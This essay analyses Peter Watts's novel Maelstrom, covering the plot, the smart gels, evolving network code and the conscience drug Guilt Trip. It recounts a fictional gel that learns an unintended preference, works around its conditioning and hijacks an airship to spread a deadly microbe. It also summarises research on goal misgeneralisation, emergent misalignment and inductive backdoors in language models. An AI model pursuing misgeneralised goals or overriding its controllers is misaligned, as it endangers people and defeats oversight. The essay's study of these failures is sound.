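# Peter Watts's novel Maelstrom: smart gels, evolved code and a spreading catastrophe

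## The novel's story and the world it is set in

*Maelstrom* is a science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Peter Watts, published by Tor Books in October 2001. It is the second book in the Rifters trilogy, named after people surgically altered to live and work on the deep-sea floor. The story follows one rifter, Lenie Clarke, across a half-ruined North America as she carries a microbe that could outcompete the existing biosphere. Artificial systems help the microbe spread, although nobody designed them to do so. Some are smart gels, which are slabs of living neurons trained to do a job, and the rest are programs that evolved unsupervised on the future internet.

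Watts came to fiction from marine biology. He earned a doctorate at the University of British Columbia in 1991 with a thesis on harbour seals, then worked as a marine-mammal biologist. SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* entry classes the trilogy that includes *Maelstrom* as hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science. The trilogy began with *Starfish* (1999), continued with *Maelstrom* and ended with *βehemoth* (2004–05), a single long novel that Tor split into two volumes, to Watts's open annoyance. *Maelstrom* is free to read on Watts's website.

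### The bomb under the Pacific

*Starfish* takes place at Beebe Station, a geothermal power plant three kilometres down on the Juan de Fuca Rift, west of Seattle. The utility that owns it, the Grid Authority, rebuilds its staff so they can work outside in the water. In the opening chapter, Clarke has machinery in place of her left lung and white caps over her corneas. Each time she leaves the station, her implants flood her sinuses and middle ears with saline so that her body contains no pockets of gas that the water pressure could crush.

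According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Starfish*, the volunteers the Grid Authority recruits are sex criminals, psychopaths, wife-beaters and child molesters, who go to the sea floor because the alternative is brainwashing. Clarke comes to suspect that their employers have damaged their minds on purpose, to keep them from wanting to leave. Watts (2004) confirms this in the opening of the third book, *βehemoth*, where Clarke recalls that the company rewrote the rifters' memories and motives, and she still cannot tell which parts of her childhood happened. This matters for *Maelstrom* because her childhood is a large part of what she sets out to avenge.

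The vent beside the station, Channer Vent, harbours ßehemoth, a microbe without DNA that has been isolated from other life for about three billion years. It does little harm at depth, but on land it would destroy all DNA-based life. By the time the Grid Authority understands this, the rifters are carrying it. Clarke then finds a nuclear bomb on the seabed, controlled by a smart gel. The bomb is meant to explode and trigger an earthquake if the microbe seems likely to escape. But, as the Kirkus Reviews critic wrote in 1999, nobody at the Grid Authority understands how the gels evaluate information, and a gel might prefer ßehemoth to ordinary life.

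The bomb goes off and turns the vent into thirty square kilometres of radioactive glass, and the earthquake and tsunami kill millions of people along the Pacific coast. The blast was meant to kill the rifters as well as the microbe, but Clarke and a second rifter, Ken Lubin, had left the target area.

### The day after

Worlds Without End's *Maelstrom* page reprints the novel's prelude, which opens sixteen hours later. Patricia Rowan, one of the executives behind the explosion, is watching casualty estimates scroll past on her contact lenses when a gel technician, Elias Murphy, comes to report a loose end. They discuss how the gel in charge of the bomb had learned to favour simple systems over complex ones and had begun acting in the microbe's favour. Rowan's people disconnected it just in time. Murphy remarks, with some venom, that from what he hears the gels did not fire the bomb. Humans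 made that decision, and Rowan holds that no rational person could blame them, given what the microbe would have done.

A smart gel, which characters also call a "head cheese", is a slab of cultured neurons that its owners train to guard data or run equipment. The one at the vent weighs about two kilograms. Maelstrom is the everyday name for what used to be the internet, which is now overrun with self-copying programs, though business and government still depend on it. These programs are known as wildlife, and they vary and evolve by natural selection. In a chapter reproduced on Entertrained's *Maelstrom / Volvox* page, one of them is ninety-four megabytes long and, after generations of change, has almost nothing in common with the code somebody originally wrote.

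The gel had passed its plan on to the network before Rowan's people cut it off. Murphy expects the plan to die out within a week or two, since no other gel has authority over anything in the physical world and nothing remains to reinforce it. Rowan orders him to hunt it down anyway. He tells her this is a scandalous waste of effort when half the coast is in the sea. She replies that she would "rather take the precautions than the risk."

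Within one day, Rowan has accepted millions of deaths to stop a microbe and then insisted on cleaning up stray code that her own expert calls harmless. Both choices are defensible on the evidence she has, but a factual error undoes them. Murphy's forecast holds only if nothing from outside reinforces the plan. Rowan assures him that her side has killed everyone who carried the microbe, but Clarke, a carrier, is still alive.

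### Ashore

She walks out of the sea in a black diving suit some 300 miles from the epicentre, according to the plot summary on Tingroom's *Maelstrom 大漩涡* page. The beach is crowded with refugees from Asia, and a high wall shuts them out of the rest of the continent, according to the publisher's description on BookTicker's *Maelstrom* page. Hovering robots called botflies patrol the strip, and peacekeepers such as Sou-Hon Perreault operate them from home. After the wave, the authorities requisition more than five thousand botflies to find the bodies between Seattle and Vancouver before typhus and cholera take hold.

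The disaster strikes a world that was already failing. Energy is scarce, and the climate has warmed enough that Watts asked an adviser which alpine trees would survive. Quebec has become the dominant economic power, which is why so many of the characters swear in Québécois French. Watts explains this premise in the acknowledgements, reproduced on Tablo's *Maelstrom* page. Ordinary people call corporate executives "corpses". Bacteria have gone from resisting antibiotics to feeding on them, and genetic engineers must ensure that a change meant for a patient does not end up in the patient's gut flora. At first, one more blight along the coast attracts little notice.

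Clarke herself wants revenge. She means to find the father who abused her, if her memories of him are real. The novelist Nalo Hopkinson (2001), who reviewed the book for *Quill and Quire*, points out that Clarke knows she has caught something and holds the whole world responsible because it has just tried to kill her. She is therefore a knowing carrier, or at least a careless one, and her alterations make her very hard to stop.

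As she moves inland, the refugees turn her into a legend, the woman with white eyes who came up from the deep. She doesn't plan or control this. Anemone, a colonial entity that has formed out of the network's wildlife, also takes up her name and helps her along.

Achilles Desjardins, an analyst at the disaster-control agency CSIRA, works out what is happening. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Maelstrom*, he discovers a new soil microbe that is poised to take over the planet, traces it to Channer Vent, and then notices that its spread matches the route of a woman who used to work there. (The review puts the vent at a depth of nearly 4,000 feet, less than half the depth in *Starfish*.) From then on, the authorities chase both the woman and the infection through a network that influences the movements of both.

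They cordon off an infected area, bring in aircraft and burn everything inside, people included. Rowan is again one of those who give the orders. She reasons that killing a million people is justified if it saves a billion, and that killing ten may be justified if it saves eleven. Clarke's later judgement of her in *βehemoth* is surprisingly mild. In Clarke's view, Rowan faced up to the deaths in every massacre she ordered, while Clarke sowed the infection and never looked back. Clarke reckons that her own victims must outnumber Rowan's by a dozen to one.

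The burning fails. Five years after Clarke came ashore, North America has collapsed except for some walled cities and disputed fronts, and Europe is rioting in fear of the microbe's arrival. In eight countries, people who want to hasten the end of the world have seized power in Clarke's name. Clarke herself is hiding in a habitat on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge with Lubin and Rowan. By then Lubin has chosen his side. He is Clarke's friend, and he will not trust Rowan because she was in command when the company took the rifters apart and rebuilt them. Clarke sees that she is responsible for more deaths than Rowan and that Lubin ought to think worse of her, and she dreads the day he notices.

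### Guilt Trip

Desjardins can kill millions of people with a single command. CSIRA, the Complex Systems Instability Response Authority (early reviewers write "Agency"), tries to keep local failures from spreading. Among other tasks, it isolates outbreaks and defuses terrorist attacks and ecological breakdowns. Its operatives watch a thousand data feeds at a time, and they have modified genes and take tailored drugs to react faster and spot patterns better. They are called 'lawbreakers, the law being the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder tends to increase.

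Whoever creates a post like that has to decide whom to trust with it. In the prelude, Rowan recalls that the people in charge gave the decision about the bomb to a gel because every human being has biases and none would let another choose which cities should burn. It occurred to no one that a gel might have biases too. For its post, CSIRA kept human beings and altered their brain chemistry.

The alteration is called Guilt Trip. In *βehemoth*, Watts describes it as a suite of artificial neurotransmitters that makes rebellion against the greater good physically impossible. An operative who tries to abuse his power has a massive epileptic seizure. Killing alone does not trigger the seizure. Under the drug, Desjardins routinely sacrifices ten people to save a hundred and sleeps well afterwards. He has never had to doubt his motives, because people with fewer scruples than he has injected them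 into him.

The operative's own sense of doing wrong presumably triggers Guilt Trip, so the drug would respond to abuse but not to duty. This is an inference from the drug's name and from the acknowledgements, where Watts thanks a neurologist for help with "the chemistry of guilt". If it is correct, Guilt Trip guards against corruption but not against error. A man who sincerely believed that a pointless massacre served the greater good would feel no guilt and have no seizure. The drug would also fail to restrain a man incapable of guilt.

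Desjardins becomes something close to that man after a woman named Alice frees him from the drug. In the opening chapter of *βehemoth*, he still fights outbreaks and repels attacks for CSIRA, nearly alone in a sixty-five-storey building that once held thousands of drugged colleagues. His territory has shrunk, but he shares it with almost nobody and has more power than before. On the roof, at sunrise, he steps over the mutilated body of a woman and tries to remember whether it was a coincidence that her name was Alice too. Nobody above him appears to know what he has become, and he is careful to hide it.

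This is the trilogy's bleak example of people made safe by chemistry. CSIRA relied on a single safeguard inside Desjardins's head, and when he lost it, he kept his access to the machinery of mass killing. Watts compares him to an amputee who runs in his dreams, because he dreams that he has a conscience and wakes without one. That could mean that he once had a conscience of his own and the cure destroyed it along with the drug, or that the drug had served as his conscience for so long that he never developed one. Either way, he misses it, at least while asleep, when he longs for the bondage itself and the blamelessness that came with it.

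### First reviews

The first reviews were largely favourable. Publishers Weekly's reviewer found more of the excitement of *Starfish* and thought Watts handled a long and tangled plot deftly. Hopkinson, whom Watts thanks in the acknowledgements for helping with an early version of the first chapters, praised the scientific extrapolation as equal to the plot and singled out the book's disturbing thoughts on the uses of conscience. But she strongly disagreed with its despairing, deterministic view of why people act as they do. That view is a basic premise of the novel, since rifters with edited memories and analysts with injected motives make sense only if an employer can adjust a person's character.

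The fullest early assessment of *Maelstrom* is James Schellenberg's January 2002 review in Challenging Destiny, which places the novel in the line of John Brunner, the British author of *The Sheep Look Up* (on environmental collapse) and *The Shockwave Rider* (on information systems turned against the individual). Brunner wrote cautionary fiction, which describes a future in the hope of preventing it. Schellenberg thought *Maelstrom* was as bleak as *The Sheep Look Up* but sometimes less shocking. He admired how Watts combined many separate fears into one failing system, but he liked the structure less. He found the novel a somewhat shapeless coda to *Starfish*, with a main twist that depends for its emotional force on a betrayal in the earlier book.

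## Smart gels: a learned preference nobody intended

By the time *Maelstrom* opens, smart gels have been in service for at least ten years. In *Starfish*, where Watts introduced them, they fly cargo airships, steer mining machines across the sea floor and have run at least one underground railway. Companies like them because living neurons find their way through rough terrain better than chips do. They are also harder for network viruses to infect, because a virus depends on what its targets have in common and no two gels share the same wiring. A news bulletin in *Starfish* credits them with a fifteen per cent fall in infections over six months, and some experts look forward to casual e-mail being safe again.

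Trainers teach a gel by giving it inputs and reinforcing the responses they want, instead of writing a program for it. When asked, one gel in *Starfish* explains that reinforcement lowers the electrical resistance along the pathways behind a response, so that a weaker stimulus will produce the same response next time, and that responses without reinforcement die out. An artificial neural network learns in a broadly similar way, except that training adjusts numbers instead of tissue. In both cases, the trainers end up with a mass of connections they did not design, and they can see what the system does but not why.

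Yves Scanlon, the Grid Authority's expert on the rifters, calls gels black boxes for this reason. Rowan answers that gels can talk, so anyone who wants to know how one reasons can ask it. Scanlon thinks the answers may be worthless, because a gel may have learned which sounds should follow which others without attaching a meaning to any of them. When Rowan points out that people also learn to talk by trial and error, Scanlon replies that people start with speech centres in the brain, which give them common ground, and that gels have nothing of the kind.

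By then the argument has practical consequences, because an international consortium has already put a gel in charge of containing ßehemoth. Its members picked the gel at random from those on the network, so that nobody could have prepared it in advance, and they all helped train it. These precautions protected the members against cheating by one another, but not against a habit the gels had picked up from their ordinary work.

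### The clock on the wall

*Starfish* contains an earlier case of a gel that learned the wrong thing. A biologist named Jarvis describes it to Joel Kita, who is piloting him down to the vent. A gel was running the London subway, including the ventilators, with a perfect record. It had learned to start the fans when a digital clock on a station wall showed certain patterns of digits, which coincided with the arrival of trains. Everyone assumed that it was responding to body heat, movement or carbon dioxide. After vandals smashed the clock, the gel didn't start the fans when a train pulled in fifteen metres underground, and the passengers who got out suffocated.

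Kita has heard the story before and is unimpressed. He says it is at least ten years old and that engineers have debugged the gels thoroughly since then. A gel has flown the airship he works with for most of a year without a mistake. But the London gel had made no mistakes either until the clock broke. A good record shows that a gel's cue has worked so far, and Kita can't know which cues the airship's gel relies on.

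The London gel relied on the wrong cue to take the right action, so it did nothing when the cue disappeared. The gel in charge of ßehemoth is much more active.

### Checkers or chess

Scanlon is the first to discover the flaw. He is in quarantine because he may be carrying the microbe, and he doubts that he will ever get out. He asks to speak to the gel, which tells him that it has no feelings and therefore no preferences. He persuades it to say, for convenience, that reinforced behaviour makes it feel good. Then he asks whether it would feel better playing chess or checkers. The gel has never played chess and has to look it up. It chooses checkers, the simpler game, without hesitation.

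Scanlon understands what this means but keeps it to himself, telling Rowan that he asked out of professional curiosity. He knows that speaking up could save the world, but his silence may save the rifters, whom he now prefers to his employers. In *Maelstrom*, Rowan reflects that nobody had thought gels might have biases, but Scanlon had.

Watts then tells the story from the perspective of the gel, identified on the network as Node 1211/BCC. It used to let files pass and destroy the self-copying programs that attacked them. Because the files were simple and unchanging while the attackers were complex, the gel learned a general rule that simpler is better, down to a minimum below which something no longer counts as a system.

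In its new post it receives data on two systems, labelled "biosphere" and "ßehemoth", and a list of signals it can send. It does not know what the labels refer to. It simulates the two systems together, finds that they cannot coexist, and calculates that ßehemoth displaces the biosphere about 71 per cent of the time. The biosphere is also full of redundancy. The gel favours the microbe, as it would have favoured a file over a virus.

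### "Somehow"

In the prelude to *Maelstrom*, the gel technician Murphy starts to explain what went wrong in technical terms, saying that his team used a "Gaussian feedforward algorithm to get around local minima". In feedforward wiring, signals run one way, from input to output. To understand a local minimum, picture the system's error as height in a hilly landscape. Training is a walk that always goes downhill, so it can get stuck in a shallow hollow even if a much deeper valley lies beyond the next ridge. "Gaussian" refers to the bell curve, so Murphy may mean that his team added random jolts to get the gels out of such hollows. This is a guess, because feedforward wiring alone would not do that and Rowan cuts him off before he can connect the terms.

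The full explanation would probably not have helped her, because a gel stuck in a local minimum does its job badly, and these gels did theirs well. In Rowan's own, more useful summary, Murphy's people taught the gels to protect data from wildlife, and the gels "somehow" turned this into their preference for simplicity. *Starfish* uses the same word at the same point in Node 1211's story. Watts says what the gels learned and what they learned it from, but he doesn't explain how one led to the other.

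The step is less mysterious than it sounds. The argument needs three premises:

1. More than one rule gives the right answer in every training case.
2. Training reinforces right answers, so the trainers' feedback cannot tell these rules apart.
3. Later, somebody gives the system a case on which the rules disagree.

Suppose the trainers show a gel 1,000 pairs, each made up of a file and a more complex intruder. The gel must keep the file and destroy the intruder. At least three different rules would produce a perfect score.

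| Rule | Training score | Microbe or biosphere? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the data and destroy the intruder | 100% | Keeps the biosphere, if the gel treats it as the thing to protect |
| Favour the simpler item | 100% | Keeps the microbe |
| Destroy whatever copies itself | 100% | Destroys both |

The third rule is not in either novel, but it fits Node 1211's old job as well as the others do, and it would have been no better for humanity.

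Adding more training cases would separate the rules only if the new cases were of a different kind. If the trainers included ten small, crude intruders attacking large and intricate databases, the second rule would score only 99 per cent, and training might then move the gel away from it. But the trainers have to know that they need such cases. If only one intruder in a thousand is simpler than its target, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The ten extra cases also would not help against the third rule.

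These premises show that a gel with a perfect score could have learned either the right rule or the wrong one. To expect the wrong one, we also need a reason it would be easier to learn. A plausible reason is that a gel can measure complexity directly from the data passing through it, but a gel that doesn't know the outside world exists is poorly placed to learn whether a computer's owner wants a given program there.

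### The same error in software

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which first circulated in 2021, twenty years after *Maelstrom*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The error became much rarer when they also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the remedy the toy example suggests.

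Another of their experiments resembles the gels more closely. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was always sensible. In a new setting with plenty of keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. It behaved as if it valued keys for their own sake, though it had never been rewarded for collecting them.

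CoinRun agents fail inside the game they know, whereas Node 1211 carries a rule from computer files to board games and then to the living world. In 2001 that transfer was much more fanciful than the rest of the idea, but experiments on large language models have since made it look less so. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user was not told about. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the wider change in behaviour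 did not appear.

That control is evidence against the idea that exposure to bad code is enough to cause bad behavior. What the examples implied about whoever was answering seems to have mattered more. The comparison with the gels is imperfect, because the training data showed bad conduct, while the gels were correctly rewarded for good conduct.

A later experiment avoids this problem. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola, Feng and colleagues trained a model to give old-fashioned names of birds, taken from a nineteenth-century book. Nothing in the data was harmful, or false by the standards of its day. Afterwards the model sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The training data fitted both a rule to use old names for birds and a rule to behave as though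 the year were about 1840. The researchers had no interest in the second rule, but the model partly adopted it.

A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about the nineteenth century, and a few bird names are enough to make it draw on that text, whereas node 1211 has to build its general rule from network traffic alone. The experiments support Watts's claim that narrow training can have broad effects, but they don't show that a system with so little background would extend a rule as far as the gel does.

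### Autopilots with a bomb

A biased filter isn't obviously dangerous. A spam filter with a learned bias against long messages will lose some of its owner's mail, but it won't try to eliminate long messages everywhere. Murphy defends the gels in a similar way, calling them "big gooey autopilots". An autopilot can lower the landing gear at the right moment without being aware of the ground. By his account, gels are likewise "just manipulating variables", so they can't be plotting against a world they don't know exists.

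He then undermines most of his case by adding that this is dangerous only if one of the variables happens to be connected to a bomb on a fault line, and one of them was. The consortium had given the gel command authority, meaning machines elsewhere would carry out its orders without human approval. A system with that much power can kill people without understanding what it is doing, because a bias in how it classifies things is enough when it decides whether to fire.

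As well as classifying, the gel plans in the ordinary sense: it compares possible actions by their results and picks one. In *Starfish*, Node 1211 notices that two of its tendencies conflict. It favours ßehemoth, but its training for the new job has conditioned it to destroy the microbe's habitat. It considers leaving the habitat alone but finds the conditioning too strong, so it looks for a way to satisfy both tendencies by first moving a living copy of ßehemoth somewhere else. In *Maelstrom*, Rowan reports that the gel hijacked an airship and was two hours from releasing half a dozen carriers into the general population.

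Murphy is right that the gel doesn't know its variables stand for forests and people, but wrong to find this reassuring, because the gel can plan competently with those variables anyway.

Watts's account is weakest in explaining why a gel would rescue ßehemoth. A gel that had only learned to sort simple things from complex ones would let the microbe pass, as it used to let files pass. To rescue it, the gel must care whether simple things survive. Guarding files might teach a gel something like this, because a guard's job is to preserve things, but neither the prelude nor Node 1211's chapter shows this happening. The key-collecting agent suggests that such a shift is possible but does not show that it is likely.

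Once Murphy knows what to look for, he can easily find the affected gels. He proposes to question them and replace those that give the wrong answers with gels from a fresh batch, which has already been grown. This is in effect Scanlon's test, and it works because somebody has already worked out which preference to ask about. Before the disaster, an interrogator would have had to think of asking about checkers without knowing about that preference.

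### Neurons in dishes

The idea of computing with living neurons predates Watts's novels. In the notes to *Starfish* he credits Masuo Aizawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who by 1992 had joined a few neurons into something like the beginnings of a logic gate. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida connected about 25,000 rat neurons to a flight simulator through a grid of 60 electrodes. The electrodes sent the culture signals about the simulated aircraft's tilt, and the culture's responses moved the controls. With training, the culture learned to keep the plane level.

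Four years later a team at the University of Reading used rat neurons to steer Gordon, a small wheeled robot that detected obstacles by sonar. Watts enjoyed Gordon's likeness to his gels, including the rows of electrodes and the first signs of unpredictable behaviour, but he thought one website went too far in calling it a nearly exact match. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose earlier work Gordon built on, considered it just another incremental step.

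In his blog post *Head Cheese Gone Wild* (2008), Watts was less amused by news that researchers at the Missouri University of Science and Technology wanted to use cultured neurons to run power grids in half a dozen countries, including China and Mexico. An article on the project suggested that traffic control and global finance might follow. Watts wrote that his trilogy had covered this scenario and that "it did not end well". He suggested that somebody send a copy to Ganesh Kumar Venayagamoorthy, the engineer in charge.

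The plan was tamer than the post implies. The rat neurons were to control simulated grids in a laboratory, and the engineers hoped to use what they learned to write conventional software for real ones. Watts's main worry was that the cultures' thought processes are opaque "by definition". That is a little too strong, since researchers can record what a culture does. But with 60 electrodes among 25,000 neurons, or about one for every 400, the recordings give a poor view of those processes.

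Researchers have since moved from rat neurons to human ones. In 2022 Kagan, Kitchen, Tran and colleagues reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* that cultures of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had improved at the video game Pong. The team gave a culture a predictable signal when it hit the ball and a burst of random noise when it missed. Many neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience". Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind that work, began selling a computer containing human neurons in 2025. In early 2026 it showed neurons on one of these machines playing the shooting game *Doom* better than chance but far worse than a good human player.

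These cultures are far smaller than the gels. The gel that the consortium put in charge weighs two kilograms, more than a human brain, and a human brain has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons as the Pong culture. Nobody has given a dish of neurons authority comparable to the gel's. The consortium's mistake is easier to repeat with ordinary software, which is already much more capable than these cultures and much cheaper to run.

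### Where an agenda comes from

A year before the power-grid post, Watts had set out his views on machine motives in *In Praise of Slavery* (2007), a response to proposals in Europe and South Korea for charters on the ethical treatment of robots. He thought the proposals reflected a familiar line of reasoning, that enough intelligence produces self-awareness, self-awareness produces a demand for rights, and denying those rights produces rebellion. Watts rejected the early steps, arguing that intelligence and self-awareness do not give a creature goals. Human beings care about survival because ancestors who didn't care, however clever they may have been, left fewer descendants.

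From this he drew a deliberately provocative moral. Following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, he held that the ethical question about a being is whether it can suffer. He concluded that a machine without fear, pain or any interest in its own existence cannot suffer, so people may enslave it with a clear conscience as long as they don't build those things in. A court in *Starfish* hears much the same argument after a religious fundamentalist destroys a gel on display at a science museum. The court acquits the defendant after expert witnesses for the defence, one of them another gel, testify that gels lack the midbrain structures needed for pain, fear or a desire to go on living.

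Watts saw a complication in robots built by a researcher named Edelman, which had artificial networks modelled on the anatomy of real mammalian brains. Natural selection has given rat brains drives of their own, and Watts worried that engineers who copied the anatomy might also copy a survival instinct or a sex drive.

A more serious complication comes from his own novel, where Node 1211 acquires an agenda even though it has no survival instinct and nothing in its story suggests that it suffers. In those two respects it is exactly the safe slave of the 2007 post. Its agenda comes from reinforcement, which like natural selection strengthens some tendencies and lets others die out. Watts allows for this in the post, writing that it takes "some process, like natural selection" to produce such drives. But his advice that builders simply not wire them in assumes that builders know what they are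 wiring, whereas Murphy's team thought it was teaching gels to guard files.

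## Wild code: how programs evolve and help the microbe spread

By the time of *Maelstrom*, wildlife has bred on the network for many generations, shaped only by which programs got copied. A gel, by contrast, has trainers who choose which of its responses to reinforce, even if they misjudge what it learns from them. The undirected evolution of wildlife ends up helping Clarke across the continent, and ßehemoth with her.

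### How the network went wild

Watts tells the network's history through its names. Arpanet became the internet, then the Net, then cyberspace, which people dropped because it suggested great empty vistas. The name Onion came later, when engineers kept adding layers to escape the congestion underneath. At first they added a backbone every decade, and eventually every few months. Each new layer stayed clear only for a while, and when Desjardins joins CSIRA, the name Onion is already giving way to Maelstrom. Watts reprints the passage in *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn*, a blog essay he wrote almost a quarter of a century after the novel.

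The trouble began with an arms race. Viruses led to filters, and filters led to polymorphic programs, which change from copy to copy so that a filter can't recognise them by a fixed pattern. Businesses also depended on worms, bots and "datahounds" that needed access to protected memory, which is normally closed to other programs. That access would help explain how predatory programs could erase their neighbours, since they would have to be able to write over them, though Watts doesn't make this connection.

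Programmers eventually got tired of rewriting their programs to beat everyone else's. Hobbyists and researchers were already breeding software in the laboratory, so programmers gave their own code genes, added a random number generator to vary it, and left the rest to natural selection. The problem, Watts writes, is that natural selection changes things.

A programmer who tests a hundred filters and breeds from the best virus hunters chooses which trait to select for, but nobody makes that choice on an open network. Suppose a copying error deletes a filter's hunting routine, and the damaged filter uses the time it saves to make more copies of itself. It will leave more descendants than the intact filters, and after enough generations few filters will hunt anything. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, some of the novel's wildlife descends from anti-virus programs that got out of control.

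### Breeder

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit the variations, and that the variations affect how many offspring they leave. None of these conditions requires flesh or DNA. Watts worked from a definition of life that he credits to the biologist Richard Dawkins, "information shaped by natural selection", and by that definition wildlife is alive.

All three conditions appear in the chapter "94 Megabytes: Breeder", which follows a single program, known by its size, as it looks for somewhere to reproduce. Inheritance appears first, when the program finds a gap of about 400 megabytes just under the operating system, enough for four copies, and completes three before something touches it. The copying must be fairly accurate, because the lineage has kept the same average size for sixty-eight generations.

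The program and its visitor compare specifications and find that they share an ancestor. They then trade random excerpts of code, each overwriting parts of the other. Both gain some subroutines and lose others, with no guarantee that either is better off. This exchange provides the variation in their evolution, and it also helps them immediately by blurring the signatures an enemy might recognise.

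Everything else in the chapter affects how many copies a program leaves. Empty space is scarce, and some predators imitate it to lure programs that are trying to copy themselves. A program that overwrites an unfamiliar one may set off a logic bomb, which is code that does damage when triggered. The only harmless neighbour is an ancient virus checker, too crude to detect what is around it. Then a predator of about 1.5 gigabytes, sixteen times the size of 94, erases the relative and attacks 94.

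94 throws out a decoy, but it fails, and the predator overwrites one of 94's archives. The code that 94 has just accepted from its partner carried a virus, which has been burrowing into one of the points where 94's code chooses between two actions. Animals run a similar risk when they mate, since contact that mixes genes can also pass on disease.

Watts jokes that the virus is a novice that hasn't yet learned that successful parasites don't kill their hosts. Whether that's true depends on how a parasite spreads, although biologists once believed it as a general rule. A parasite that reaches new hosts quickly loses little by killing the old one. In Maelstrom, hosts swap code with unfamiliar programs and may be erased a moment later anyway, so a deadly parasite could do very well.

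### A two per cent advantage

Selection on the network doesn't need such dramatic differences between programs. Suppose that one program in a million carries a variation that lets it leave 2 per cent more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.02 each time. To reach one to one it must grow a millionfold, which takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.02), or about 698 generations. If a generation lasts one second, the takeover looks like this:

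| Generation | Share with the variation | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 350 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 min 50 s |
| 698 | 1 in 2 | 11 min 38 s |
| 930 | 99 in 100 | 15 min 30 s |

Halfway to the takeover, a sample of a hundred programs would probably include no carriers. In humans, whose generations last about twenty-five years, the same change would take more than 17,000 years.

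The calculation leaves out luck. Under standard assumptions about random variation in the number of offspring, a single new program with a 2 per cent advantage has only about a 4 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, because accidents usually wipe it out while it is rare. On average, the same useful variation would have to appear about twenty-five times to take hold. Waiting for those repeats would seriously delay adaptation in elephants, but would hardly delay it in programs because they live for only a fraction of a second.

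### Why wildlife carries her name

In the prelude, Murphy calls the gel's plan a meme, Dawkins's word for an idea that spreads by being copied. He expects the meme to die out for lack of reinforcement, because Rowan has purged the records, broken the correlations and eliminated the carriers.

Clarke's survival undoes all three measures. She carries the microbe, people who meet her create new records, and the outbreaks along her route connect her with ßehemoth again. From here a reader can work out how her name becomes useful to programs that know nothing about her. The following steps are an inference from the rules Watts sets up:

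1. Other gels still guard data on the network, and some of them have picked up the meme. For wildlife, a gel is a predator that decides what passes and what dies.
2. A gel with the meme favours ßehemoth. As traffic links Clarke to the microbe, the gel becomes more lenient towards data about her.
3. A program picks up a scrap of text about Clarke, and a gel that would otherwise have destroyed it lets it through.
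4. Its copies inherit the scrap and get through as well, so programs that carry her name become more common.
5. The gels now handle more traffic about Clarke, which gives the meme the reinforcement that Murphy thought it would never get.

The gels need to be only slightly lenient. If a gel destroys 50 per cent of ordinary intruders but only 49 per cent of those that mention Clarke, 51 carriers survive for every 50 others, which is the 2 per cent advantage in the table.

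On this reading, Rowan was right to order Murphy to replace the tainted gels, even though Murphy thought it wasteful. Without those gels, Clarke's name is useless to wildlife, and copying it only wastes time. But the programs work in minutes, and Murphy's people have to find and swap physical slabs of tissue.

According to the synopsis in the Urubos catalogue, a colonial superorganism then assembles itself from the wildlife and begins to manipulate the real world in Clarke's name, for reasons no human programmed. This superorganism, Anemone, may resemble a Portuguese man-of-war, which is a colony of many small bodies, some of which catch food while others digest it or reproduce. Programs that depend on Clarke's name also have a common interest, because anything that makes her better known among the gels helps them all.

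Anemone is the weakest part of the scheme as evolutionary biology, because a common interest isn't usually enough to hold a colony together. A program that carried her name but did none of the colony's work would get the same safe passage and have more time to copy itself. Animal colonies limit this kind of cheating largely because their members are clones, so a member that gives up its own reproduction still passes on its genes through the others. Wildlife trades code with any relative it meets, which ought to make cheats common.

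Anemone helps the microbe by helping Clarke, who sheds ßehemoth wherever she goes. The publisher's description on Apple Books has something vast and inhuman reaching out to her from the network. Any help that keeps her free and moving also keeps people talking about her, which produces more of the material that protects the programs. Anemone could therefore spread the microbe across North America without representing it at all, whereas the gel at the vent had a variable for ßehemoth and favoured it.

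### Does Anemone want anything?

The wild code picks out one woman and acts on her behalf, which people would call loyalty, but it could have evolved to do this without intending anything. Bee orchids evolved to deceive bees without any intention to do so. Their flowers resemble female bees because males that tried to mate with the orchids' ancestors carried off their pollen.

One way to tell an aim from a useful habit is to block the usual route and see what happens. An orchid whose bees have died out goes on producing the same flower. Node 1211, the gel at the vent, looked for another plan when its conditioning ruled out the obvious one. This test is hard to apply to Anemone, which evolves so fast. If one trick fails, the programs that rely on it die and others with a different trick replace them, perhaps within seconds. To Clarke, this would look the same as a mind changing its plan.

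In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it will do. By that standard, Anemone may well have aims. But it would do whatever gets its programs copied, even if that didn't protect Clarke. Unlike a loyal friend, it would drift away from her if the gels began to favour some other name.

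The third book offers some support for this colder view. According to the description of *βehemoth* on Margins, digital monsters have taken Clarke's name by then. In the novel's opening chapters, Clarke and Lubin are listening for radio signals in mid-Atlantic when an intruder crashes both their channels and screams obscenities at them. Lubin's weary reaction shows that this has happened before. If the intruder is one of the monsters, as seems likely, sharing a name with it does not protect Clarke.

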